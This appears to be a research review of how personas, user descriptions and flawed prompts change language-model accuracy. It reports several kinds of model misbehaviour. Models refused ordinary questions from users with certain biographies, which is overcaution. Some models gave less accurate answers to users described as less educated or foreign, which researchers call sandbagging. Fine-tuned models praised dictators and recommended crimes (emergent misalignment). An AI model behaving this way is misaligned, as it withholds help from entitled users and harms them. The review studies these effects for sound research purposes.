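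Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave nine chat-trained models 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, with a total of 21,575 questions. Some expert roles were the same for a whole task, such as "expert in biology". For others, a language model read each question and wrote three descriptions, from broad to narrow, such as an expert in history, in ancient history and in Minoan civilization.

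The expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The best result came from giving Llama-3.1-70B the middle level of description, which improved its performance in 37 percent of the tasks and harmed it in none. With the narrowest descriptions, however, Gemma-2-27B did worse in 22 percent of the tasks and better in only half as many. On average, only the experts tailored to the question, not the fixed ones, brought a significant gain.

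Part of this gain may come from hints in the tailored descriptions rather than from the skill they claim. "Expert in modular arithmetic" suggests a method for solving the problem. In one task, the model had to answer from a passage that contradicted well-known facts. One of the researchers' sample descriptions for this task was of an expert in applying information from a text even if it contradicts prior knowledge, which is practically an instruction for how to answer. Expert roles helped or did no harm on this task in every model.

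The researchers also added details that should not matter, such as "Your name is Victor" or "Your favorite color is green". In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. For each task, they recorded the worst result from twelve names or six colors, which exaggerates the effect because the worst of several results will usually be below average by chance. But names and colors also lowered accuracy significantly on average.

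A favorite color is not evidence of low skill, so author inference does not explain the drop. It looks more like the general brittleness that Gourabathina and colleagues observed in medical cases. Such brittleness could also produce small positive or negative effects when a prompt assigns an expert role, so a study should compare expert roles both with no role and with irrelevant roles of similar length.

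### Lower exam scores and different open-ended answers

The least favorable of these studies, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), found that expert roles consistently lowered MMLU scores. In the main comparison, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent without a role to 68.0 percent with a very short description of an expert and 66.3 percent with a long one. The study also tested roles that did not match the question. The table shows MMLU accuracy for five models, the last two of which were trained on step-by-step solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

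| Model | No role | Average of 12 roles | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

Llama's 22-point loss is too large to be mainly a loss of knowledge. Its accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3 to 21.8 percent, and a model without that knowledge could still get 25 percent by guessing, so Llama had probably stopped answering many questions in the expected form. Part of the loss may also come from replacing the model's default system prompt, a text before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. The prompt without a role included that text, and with an empty system prompt Llama scored only 64.0 percent.

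Results were more mixed on open-ended requests, where another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Long expert descriptions improved five of eight kinds of answer, including reasoning (by 0.40 points) and science (by 0.60), but made coding worse by 0.65 points. Qwen2.5-7B's average across all eight was almost the same with an expert description (7.53) as without one (7.56). Mistral-7B did worse on every kind, and its average fell from 8.74 to 7.16.

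Hu and colleagues argue that an expert role helps with what models learn in chat training, such as tone and layout, but harms what they learn in pretraining, such as facts. In one example, a model had to write an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. Without a role, it wrote two plain sentences. When given the role of a writing expert, it added a subject line and a numbered list of points, and its grade rose from 7 to 9. In another example, Mistral without a role correctly gave 35/36 as the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, but it miscounted the outcomes when given the role of a math expert.

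The division is not clean, since reasoning improved and mathematics did not. To explain the lost facts, the researchers suggest that a role may activate instruction following, which then interferes with recall, but they did not test this inside a model. The grades could also have improved because the grading model is biased toward headings and lists, in which case the expert role would make an answer look more professional without making it more correct.

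Hu and colleagues used these results to build PRISM, a system that learns when a role helps. The model answers practice questions with and without an expert role and judges which answer is better. A small added component then learns to imitate the expert-role answers that were judged better, and a switch decides for each request whether to use it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the switch turned the component on for about 6 percent of MMLU questions, so accuracy stayed at 71.7 percent. The average grade for open-ended answers rose to 7.76.

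### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. In the table above, Qwen2.5-7B was 2.1 points more accurate as a matching expert than in an average role, but 2.7 points less accurate than without any role. Salewski and colleagues compared roles with each other, while Zheng and colleagues compared roles with no role, so both could be right about the same model.

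The effect of describing an expert also depends on the task. MMLU mostly tests whether a model knows a fact and picks the right letter, and a description can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. It can improve an open-ended answer in more ways, because the model chooses what to include and how to present it. Longer descriptions lowered MMLU scores more than shorter ones in Hu and colleagues' main comparison, but improved some kinds of open-ended answers more.

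The effect of a role also varies with how the model was trained. In Hu and colleagues' tests, models with more training in following system prompts lost more accuracy on MMLU when given a role. Whether the role was in the system prompt or the user's message mattered for Llama but made little difference for Qwen. The two R1 models got better grades for reasoning, coding and science with every role, even roles unrelated to the subject. Hu and colleagues suggest that any long introduction leads such models to reason at greater length.

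None of these studies tested the most recent models, and Hu and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. If chat training now makes a model answer as competently as it can by default, an expert role should help even less, but these studies cannot confirm that.

### Why a novice label can do more than an expert label

In the worked example, the predicted bug rate was $0.05+0.25w$, where $w$ is the probability that the programmer is careless. If chat training has reduced $w$ to 2 percent for prompts without a skill label, the predicted bug rate is 5.5 percent. A label that made the model certain the programmer is careful would lower the rate by only half a point, to 5 percent, while a label that made it certain the programmer is careless would raise the rate by 24.5 points, to 30 percent. So if a chat-trained model already writes close to its best, finding no benefit from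 expert labels does not show that the model ignores labels. Researchers also need to test novice labels.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested roles with six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points per level, which would add up to about 3.5 points from the lowest to the highest, though the graduate role did not fit the pattern. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy followed the order of the levels in 51 to 88 percent of the tasks, but in the Qwen models it mostly did not. Real people without schooling would trail graduates by far more than 3.5 points on questions about law or chemistry, so the models imitated the difference only weakly. Hu and colleagues also cite work by Kumar and colleagues in which models failed to play characters who perform badly.

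Roles had a much larger effect when they changed how the model wrote. Salewski and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe types of cars as people of different ages would, then had an image model use the descriptions to identify cars in photographs. The image model was right about 4 percent of the time with descriptions written as a two-year-old, compared with 54.9 percent for those written as a twenty-year-old. In the two-year-old role, ChatGPT said similar things about every car, such as that it had big wheels. This is quality matching in that the output became less useful for the same task, but a user who asks for a toddler's description presumably wants one.

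The age labels also affected Vicuna's choices in a game with two slot machines and ten turns. Its earnings rose with the assigned age up to 20 and did not change significantly between 20 and 60.

Maia-2, the chess model that takes players' ratings as input, shows that a label can strongly affect a model's output when training has connected it to real behavior, in this case the moves in millions of rated games. A chat model's training data contains far fewer exam answers reliably labeled with the writer's education.

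### Playing a part or inferring an author

A chat-trained model can follow "You are an uneducated person" as an instruction to play a character. It doesn't need to infer anything, because the prompt specifies who the character is. A model that infers an author should respond to the label even if nobody has asked it to play a role.

The experiments with roles mostly measure the first of these. They used chat-trained models, addressed as "you", and Hu and colleagues found that sensitivity to roles grew with training in following system prompts. The role can also bring in stereotypes. In an experiment with ChatGPT-3.5 that Hu and colleagues cite as evidence of bias, the model's scores on reasoning tasks were on average 33 percent lower in the role of a physically disabled person than in that of an able-bodied one. In some answers, the model wrongly assumed that a physical disability affects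 a person's ability to solve a math problem.

The experiments with markers and web addresses come closer to testing author inference, because those models had no chat training or instruction to play a part. They only predicted text likely to follow the label. But a marker describes a sentence and an address describes a website, so neither experiment isolates the writer's skill.

A cleaner test would give a base model the start of a code file with a note about the file's author, such as "Homework, first-year student" or "Maintained by the core team". The code below the note and the next task would stay the same. If the model infers an author, it should write more bugs below the student note. Adding an instruction to write correct code should also help less than it would with a chat-trained model that is only playing a student. A third, irrelevant note of the same length would show how much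 of the difference comes from adding any text at all.

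## Descriptions of the person asking

A role such as "You are an expert in physics" describes whoever writes the answer. Users also describe themselves, and chat applications with a memory feature can add those details to later prompts. But in a chat the assistant writes the answer, so it has no obvious reason to write the list function carelessly just because the careless programmer asked for it. If descriptions of a weak user do make answers less accurate, the cause must usually be something other than the model continuing the user's own text.

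The model may be imitating the people who answer such users. Suppose that experts on a forum answer 90 percent of professionals' questions but only 60 percent of beginners' questions, and other members answer the rest. If experts are right 95 percent of the time and other members 60 percent, professionals get a correct answer 91.5 percent of the time and beginners 81 percent. A model that had learned this pattern would answer beginners less accurately without copying anything beginners wrote.

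Chat training may also have taught the model to tell users what they already believe, to refuse questions that seem risky coming from a particular person, or to leave out difficult material. Another possibility is that the description just distracts the model.

### Sandbagging

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues gave models short biographies of "very educated" or "very uneducated" users along with questions from TruthfulQA, a test that targets common misconceptions. The models gave less accurate answers to the users described as uneducated. The researchers called this sandbagging, which usually means underperforming on purpose, though lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the models did so deliberately.

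In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) point out that the experiment used only one set of questions, tested no publicly available models and did not report accuracy without a biography. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the uneducated biography lowered accuracy or the educated one raised it.

Their own experiment included that baseline. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all old models now, on 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. One biography describes Jimmy, a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'" and repairs old cars. Another describes Alexei, a man from a Russian village who speaks imperfect English. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. Accuracy was generally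 lowest for users who were both.

Jimmy differs from a Harvard neuroscientist in much more than education, so the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording. The table shows the models' accuracy with these biographies.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, educated | Iran, educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
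| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 80.4% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 48.4% | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 77.4% | 74.1% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |

Only Claude showed the expected pattern, with a small loss for the less educated American and a large one for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant difference. Llama 3 lost 12 to 23 points on SciQ with every biography, and it did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, most of the biographies raised its score. Llama 3's results look more like distraction by the biographies than a response to education.

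### Refusals

Much of Claude's loss came from questions it did not answer, which the researchers did not count as correct. Claude refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography and 3.0 percent for less educated Americans. Its accuracy fell by an average of about 11 points across the five less educated Iranian and Chinese biographies with published scores, so the 7 extra points of refusals could explain more than half of that loss. This is a rough estimate, because the refusal rate also covers Alexei, whose accuracy appears only in a chart.

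Some refusals look like misplaced caution. Claude was asked what type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat. It correctly answered "nuclear" when the prompt had no biography, but told the Russian user that it would not discuss explosives. In other cases, it declined because the subject seemed unrelated to the user's life. For example, it refused to say when ovulation usually occurs, because the user had mentioned fishing and folk music.

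Refusals do not explain all of the lost accuracy. With six other less educated biographies, GPT-4 almost never refused, but its errors still lowered its accuracy on SciQ from 96.2 percent to between 93.1 and 94.1 percent. Education may not have caused these errors, since GPT-4 showed no such loss with the matched pairs. A later version of the paper, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), reports no systematic difference between real and generated biographies. However, the real ones all came from PhD students, so this comparison cannot show whether the generated biographies caricatured less educated people and thereby exaggerated the effect.

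### Descriptions that do not fit the question

A description can also do harm when it doesn't indicate the user's ability. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six models on about 4,000 questions from five datasets, placing a one-sentence description of the user before each question. Some descriptions fit the question, such as a trainee researcher in biological rhythms asking about a pioneer of that field. Others were random, such as an aspiring shipbroker asking the same question. They also instructed the models to act as objective question-answering assistants.

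The losses were most consistent on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". All six models did significantly worse there with a random description than with no description.

| Model | No description | Fitting description | Random description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
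| Llama 3.2 | 48.0% | 46.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |

Claude Sonnet 3 lost 55 percent of its baseline accuracy. Random guessing among three answers would be right about a third of the time, so a score of 18 percent suggests the model often gave no usable answer. The effect also depended on the questions. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, Sonnet 3 fell from 87.6 to 60.0 percent, but no other model lost more than about a point.

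To see what went wrong, Akpinar and colleagues sorted 2,000 cases in which a random description had changed whether the answer was correct. The categories overlap. In 868 cases, the model claimed not to know an answer it had given without the description. In 565, it remarked that the question didn't match the user, and in 206 it refused to answer for that reason. In 229, it withheld information because of the intentions it attributed to the user. Only 65 were ethical refusals, such as refusing to tell a safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli.

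Most of these failures therefore don't look like attempts to answer as a less able person would. The models could usually still answer the questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a random description changed Sonnet 3.5's accuracy by 22.1 percent of its baseline. With the instruction to be objective, the change was only 0.3 percent.

Other experiments suggest that irrelevant personal details affect models in general. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, simulated users by adding either a profile or a randomly chosen past conversation to the prompt. On 514 exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any run without one. A random conversation gives little evidence of the user's education, so distraction is the simpler explanation. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that stored user profiles significantly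 changed scores on tests of emotional understanding in 11 of 15 models, mostly for the worse.

### Answering as the user

In a few cases, the assistant did write as the person asking. When Jimmy, a less educated user, asked about the amniotic egg, Claude 3 Opus replied that its own schooling had focused on practical things and that it knew more about car repair and whittling, which are details from Jimmy's biography. In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, a model that had read about an orthodontist claimed to be one and said it couldn't answer a question about a European river. They counted this kind of confusion in 35 of the 2,000 cases.

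The prompts may have encouraged Claude to imitate the user's language, because a description placed directly before a question can look like a role for the model to play. Imitating the user's language doesn't require giving a worse answer. For example, Claude correctly told Alexei, in broken English, that the diagram he was asking about was a bar graph.

There is less evidence that models imitate people who give worse answers to weak users. Akpinar and colleagues compared descriptions of users with different levels of authority on the subject. On PubMedQA, Sonnet 3 answered 49.2 percent of questions correctly for users with low authority, such as a high school student with a science project, and 44.6 percent for leading experts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored lower for users with low authority (33.0 percent) than for experts (37.8 percent). Descriptions that implied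 a low reading level did reduce Sonnet 3's accuracy on PubMedQA, which was 31.0 percent for these users and 40.8 percent for advanced readers. For Sonnet 3.5, the gap was only about one point.

*Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) found that GPT-4o and a medical version of Llama answered drug safety questions less accurately for highly educated users. These results do not support a general rule that less educated users get worse answers, though a model could imitate different answerers in different fields.

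### Agreeing with the user

Poole-Dayan and colleagues, following Perez and colleagues, suggest that training on ratings may be partly responsible. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give less educated users popular misconceptions. The results for GPT-4 and Llama 3 fit this explanation, because both were significantly less accurate for less educated users only on the TruthfulQA questions designed to exploit models' weaknesses. Claude showed no such difference, and its largest drops in accuracy were on SciQ, which does not target misconceptions.

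An experiment with the older Llama-2-13b-chat suggests the opposite. In *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, the model correctly solved a school math problem, and the user then insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. The experimenter steered the model's estimate of the user's education using directions like those from the Harvard dashboard project.

| Steering | Accepts a wrong correction | Accepts a right correction |
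|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |

A random direction of the same size changed almost nothing. The model deferred more to users it represented as educated, whether they were right or wrong, so a less educated user who was mistaken was more likely to end up with the correct answer. This result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to flatter less educated users, though it comes from one old model and from users disputing an answer, which is different from asking a question.

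A user's opinion about the question seems to matter more than who the user is. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that when users stated an opinion, nine models' accuracy on philosophy questions fell by an average of 14 percentage points without personal context and 15 with it. For eight of the nine models, personal context did not significantly change how often they agreed with a wrong opinion. Stored conversations can contain such opinions as well as personal details. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) observes that models with access to a user's history often repeat what the user said earlier instead of giving the facts.

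### Simpler answers from newer models

Tests of newer models have found more omissions than errors. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4,320 versions of 60 low-risk medical questions in English and Chinese, varying the wording without describing the user. The models answered every question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But when the wording suggested that the user knew little about health, the answers left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. Another model scored the answers against a list of required points for each question, so plain language alone should not have lowered the score.

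*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions more directly by asking five open-weight models 500 questions, many at graduate level, with and without a statement that the user had a disability. In one case, a model was told that the user was blind and used a screen reader. It replaced nearly all the mathematics in its explanation of the Higgs boson with metaphors, even though being blind is no evidence that someone can't follow a derivation.

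The study's main index is hard to interpret because most of its parts count reductions in technical content but treat increases as zero, so even random differences between two answers would give a positive score. A standard readability formula, whose score can rise or fall, gives better evidence. By that measure, answers were 0.86 school grades lower on average after users mentioned a disability, with a margin of error that excluded zero. The shift is small, but it suggests that models simplify even when the description gives no evidence of lower ability.

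Simplification can't directly explain the losses on multiple-choice tests, since a model can't make an option letter simpler. Most of what Xu and colleagues found wouldn't show up in a test that records only the letter.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Different measurements would separate these causes.

| Explanation | Measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people who answer such users | Give a base model the question and description as a forum page to continue | Accuracy falls with the user's apparent ability, without any chat training |
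| Agreement-seeking | Record which wrong answers the model gives, before and after training on ratings | The errors match beliefs common among such users, and become more frequent after the training |
| Safety refusals | Count refusals separately from wrong answers | Accuracy is unchanged on questions that the model answers with and without the description |
| Simplification | Ask for an option letter and an explanation, and check the explanation for essential points | The letter stays correct, but the explanation leaves points out |
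| Distraction | Say that the description is of someone other than the user, or replace it with unrelated text of the same length | The loss remains |

A study should also vary the user's ability independently of whether their field matches the question. A retired fisherman who asks about cell biology is both less qualified and from an unrelated field, so either could cause a worse answer. Comparing the answers given to a cell biologist, a beginner in cell biology, an expert in maritime law and a beginner in maritime law would separate the two effects.

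Testing whether a description of the person asking changes a model's answers requires running each question several times without the description, because answers vary between runs even when the prompt is the same. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) measures how far irrelevant facts about a user change a model's stated reasoning, and counts only changes larger than the model's ordinary variation. It found such changes in all four models it tested, but a change in reasoning doesn't necessarily make the answer worse.

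## Author inference or continuation of surface patterns

Two things besides author inference and surface continuation could explain the results on code, wrong examples, typos and chess. One is confusion, where the prompt is so unlike the training text that the model's predictions get worse in general. The other is loss of task information, where the flaw in the prompt has removed or garbled something that even an expert would need. A fall in accuracy alone is consistent with all four explanations.

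### How induction heads copy

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism for continuing surface patterns. Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later reaches "Dr" again. An attention head in an early layer has already added information about the preceding token to each token's activations, so the activations at "Okafor" contain the information that "Dr" came before it. At the second "Dr", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses this information to attend to "Okafor" and make it more probable as the next token. In general, if B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more probable after the next A.

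The researchers identified such heads by giving models a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's probability. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on phrases learned in training and must follow a general rule that works for any A and B, which would include bugs as well as surnames.

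Some induction heads also match text that is similar but not identical. One such head, in a model with 13 billion parameters, processed a list that labels each line by type, such as 1 for a month and a fruit ("June grape") and 2 for a color and an animal ("purple frog"). On a new line, about 65 percent of the head's attention went to the labels of earlier lines of the same type. Surface continuation can therefore involve fairly abstract patterns, so it could still explain an error that doesn't literally copy one in the prompt.

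It is uncertain how much of a large model's behavior induction heads explain. When Olsson and colleagues removed them from small models made only of attention layers, the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on tasks with ten demonstrations. They also studied "function vector" heads, which produce a compact representation of the task. Adding that representation to a model's activations can make it do the task without demonstrations. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the function vector heads seriously hurt performance, but removing induction heads hurt it about as little as removing random heads, as long as the researchers kept the function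 vector heads.

A model that has read several wrong answers might therefore represent the task as "give the opposite label". This would still be surface continuation, because it involves no estimate of the writer, but it would not be token copying. In Halawi and colleagues' toy task, the five false induction heads they removed from GPT-J had raised the wrong label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, as expected if the heads copy labels. But Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads tend to score highly on the test for heads that represent the task, and vice versa, so removing the five may also have removed part of GPT-J's representation of the task.

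### What each explanation predicts

An experiment can help separate author inference from surface continuation by putting one kind of flaw in the prompt and looking for another kind in the output, such as misspelled comments in the prompt and bugs in the code that follows. Author inference predicts more bugs if programmers who misspell comments also write more bugs. Suppose that careless programmers are twice as likely as careful ones to misspell a comment. With the bug rates from the earlier worked example, a misspelled comment doubles the odds that the programmer is careless from 0.43 to 0.86, and the predicted bug rate rises from 12.5 to 16.5 percent. Surface continuation predicts more misspellings but no more bugs. A confused model might make more mistakes of every kind, so this experiment does not distinguish confusion from author inference.

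A rise of four percentage points is also hard to detect. An experimenter would need about 1,200 functions in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of finding it at the usual significance level, and the Copilot study had about 25.

A cue with no task content, such as a note that a first-year student wrote the file, gives the model nothing to copy and removes nothing it needs. If the model infers an author from the cue, the quality of its output should shift toward what that author would write. If the note instead confuses the model because it is unusual, an equally unusual note naming an expert should lower quality just as much.

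Comparing rare flaws with common ones also helps to separate confusion from author inference. Suppose that careless programmers make a common mistake in 30 percent of their functions and careful ones in 5 percent, and that both make another mistake a hundred times less often. Either mistake multiplies the odds that the author is careless by 6, so a Bayesian model should write equally poor code after both. But the rare mistake is much more surprising, with a loss of 6.7 nats compared with 2.1 for the common one. If surprise makes the model's code worse, the code should be worse after the rare mistake than after the common one.

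Finally, an experimenter can keep the flawed prompt and steer the model with a direction computed from ordinary text by skilled and unskilled writers. If a low estimate of the writer's skill caused the bad output, steering should restore quality, though it can't supply a number that the prompt leaves out. If copying caused the bad output, removing the copying heads should help more than steering.

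| Explanation | Other kinds of flaw in the output | Cue with no task content | Rare flaws compared with common ones | Adding a skill direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author inference | More, if the same writers tend to make both | Quality follows the skill suggested | Equal harm if equally strong evidence of low skill | Restores quality |
| Surface continuation | No increase | No effect | Equal harm if equally easy to copy | Little effect |
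| Confusion | More | Harm from any unusual text | Rare flaws do more harm | Helps only if it also makes the prompt seem more familiar |
| Loss of task information | More, if the task needs the lost detail | No effect | Depends on what is lost | No effect |

The evidence for author inference from code is mixed. Codex failed new tasks in which copying an earlier bug would rarely have mattered, but Copilot wrote no safer database commands in a file that handled its password properly. Results with wrong examples mostly support surface continuation, since models repeated the particular wrong label or kept the structure of the failed draft. Typos seem to do harm by damaging the input, since they had little effect in an irrelevant sentence, though base models also mirrored apparent misspellings. The strongest evidence for author inference comes from chess, where a skill direction recovered about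 half of the performance lost after random openings.

### Truthfulness as a shared trait

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* tests whether a model can infer truthfulness as a trait that carries over from one subject to another. A health agency and a good newspaper, for example, might share this trait along with features of style.

The researchers asked Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, questions from TruthfulQA. They used its activations on each question, before it began to answer, to train probes that predicted whether the answer would be true. The best probe scored about 65 percent on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, which was better than guessing. Its score rose as the model read more of the question. The wording may have indicated whether a truthful or a gullible source was likely to answer. But the probe could also have detected that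 a question was difficult or contained a false assumption, which doesn't require the model to infer an author.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca, training it further on a small set of examples. Training on true answers raised its share of true answers to 164 other questions from 39.0 to 74.4 percent, and training on false answers lowered it to 9.8 percent. The questions share almost no facts, so Alpaca seems to have learned something general. However, part of what it learned may have been to say "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54.2 to 59.4 percent, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 30.7 percent.

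Putting twenty true answers in the prompt, without any training, also made Alpaca considerably more truthful on other questions, though putting in ten did not. Alpaca couldn't have improved this way by copying facts from the prompt, but it could have copied a habit of saying "no".

To control what truthful sources had in common, the researchers also created an artificial dataset of equations. Each line names a source and gives an equation with an invented operator. Every operator has a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, a truthful source usually gives 5 as the result for 3 and 2, while an untruthful source usually gives 1. The researchers trained a small transformer on seven sources and four operators, but left out four of the sources' equations with the fourth operator.

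In one version, two of the three sources with complete records were usually right about every operator, and the third was usually wrong about every one. The model favored true answers on the fourth operator for a source that had been truthful about the first three, and false answers for an untruthful source. In the other version, each source with a complete record was truthful about only two operators. The model had still seen true answers for all four, but it favored false answers on the fourth for the source that had been truthful about the first three. The most similar source in its training data was untruthful about the fourth. The model reliably extended a source's truthfulness to the fourth operator only when truthful sources resembled each other.

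Probes could read both the true and the false answer from the activations, whichever kind of source the line named. This suggests that the model computed both and then selected one, much as Maia-2 retains information about the board at low ratings. The same reasoning should apply to programming skill. If programmers who made mistakes on one task were no more likely to make them on others, the bug in the planet function would not help predict whether the list function has one. The experiment's main limitation is that every line names its source, so the model never has to infer the source from the writing.

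### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

Training on one narrow subject can also change how a model behaves on others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means malicious or unethical, not just worse than the model could do. The model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security class.

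Inference about the writer's character can explain this contrast more easily than copying code patterns can, because the code was nearly the same in both cases. Someone who gives users vulnerable code without telling them is probably malicious, but someone who writes it for a class is not.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They reproduced the effect by training on insecure code and found a stronger effect when they trained on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, for example, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

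Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after the harmful training. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that models learn many personas in pretraining, and that harmful fine-tuning strengthens those that make the training answers more probable. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) connected similar features in open models to web documents, many of them stories about villains and domination.

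If these models infer a trait, it does not seem to be incompetence. Strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal advice but no more factual errors, though strengthening one sarcasm feature did produce errors. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) found no detectable loss of accuracy on MMLU exam questions in four models fine-tuned on insecure code. Emergent misalignment may therefore show a model generalizing from the character of an implied writer, but it is not an example of quality matching.

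### Challenges to the persona explanation

Nadaf's own results are mixed. Nadaf showed a Qwen2.5 model the same answers after a description of either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and found directions in the model's activations that distinguished the two speakers across four subjects. Blocking these directions during harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. But the model also stopped giving the kind of bad advice found in its training data, so it may simply have lost the ability to portray a bad adviser.

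Nadaf also repeated the comparison with insecure code for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after ordinary insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after the classroom version. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the contrast that most strongly suggested inference about intent, although the rates were low and it covered only one model.

Harmful training also probably doesn't produce one coherent character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) asked fine-tuned models which of two AI systems they resembled, an aligned one or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice nearly always chose the misaligned system, but the model trained on insecure code always chose the aligned one, even though it gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts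 on 65 percent of test questions. This doesn't rule out a persona, since a deceitful character would also claim to be harmless, but the different datasets don't seem to produce the same one.

Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to represent people at all. Costa and Vicente had models answer a moral questionnaire in 100 different roles. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose either end of the scale 73 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent before training and 48 percent after training on secure code. Its answers in a given role also became less consistent.

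Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment depends on how similar a prompt is to the training data. The fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that were further from the harmful data in the original model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the same content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent.

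These findings count against a complete switch to an evil persona. But the mixture formula does not predict a complete switch, because each new prompt is further evidence about who is writing. A model could infer a malicious writer when the prompt resembles the harmful data and an ordinary assistant when it does not.

### Evidence in training data and evidence in prompts

In most of these experiments, the harmful material was in the training data and not in the later questions. In terms of Bayes' rule, fine-tuning would mainly change the prior, while a harmful example in the prompt would enter through the likelihood. The processes inside the model also differ, because fine-tuning changes its parameters over thousands of examples, but a model inferring a trait from a prompt reads one text with its parameters fixed. Fine-tuning may not involve inference at all. Nadaf describes an alternative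 in which the changes that help a model write insecure code also happen to affect its other behavior.

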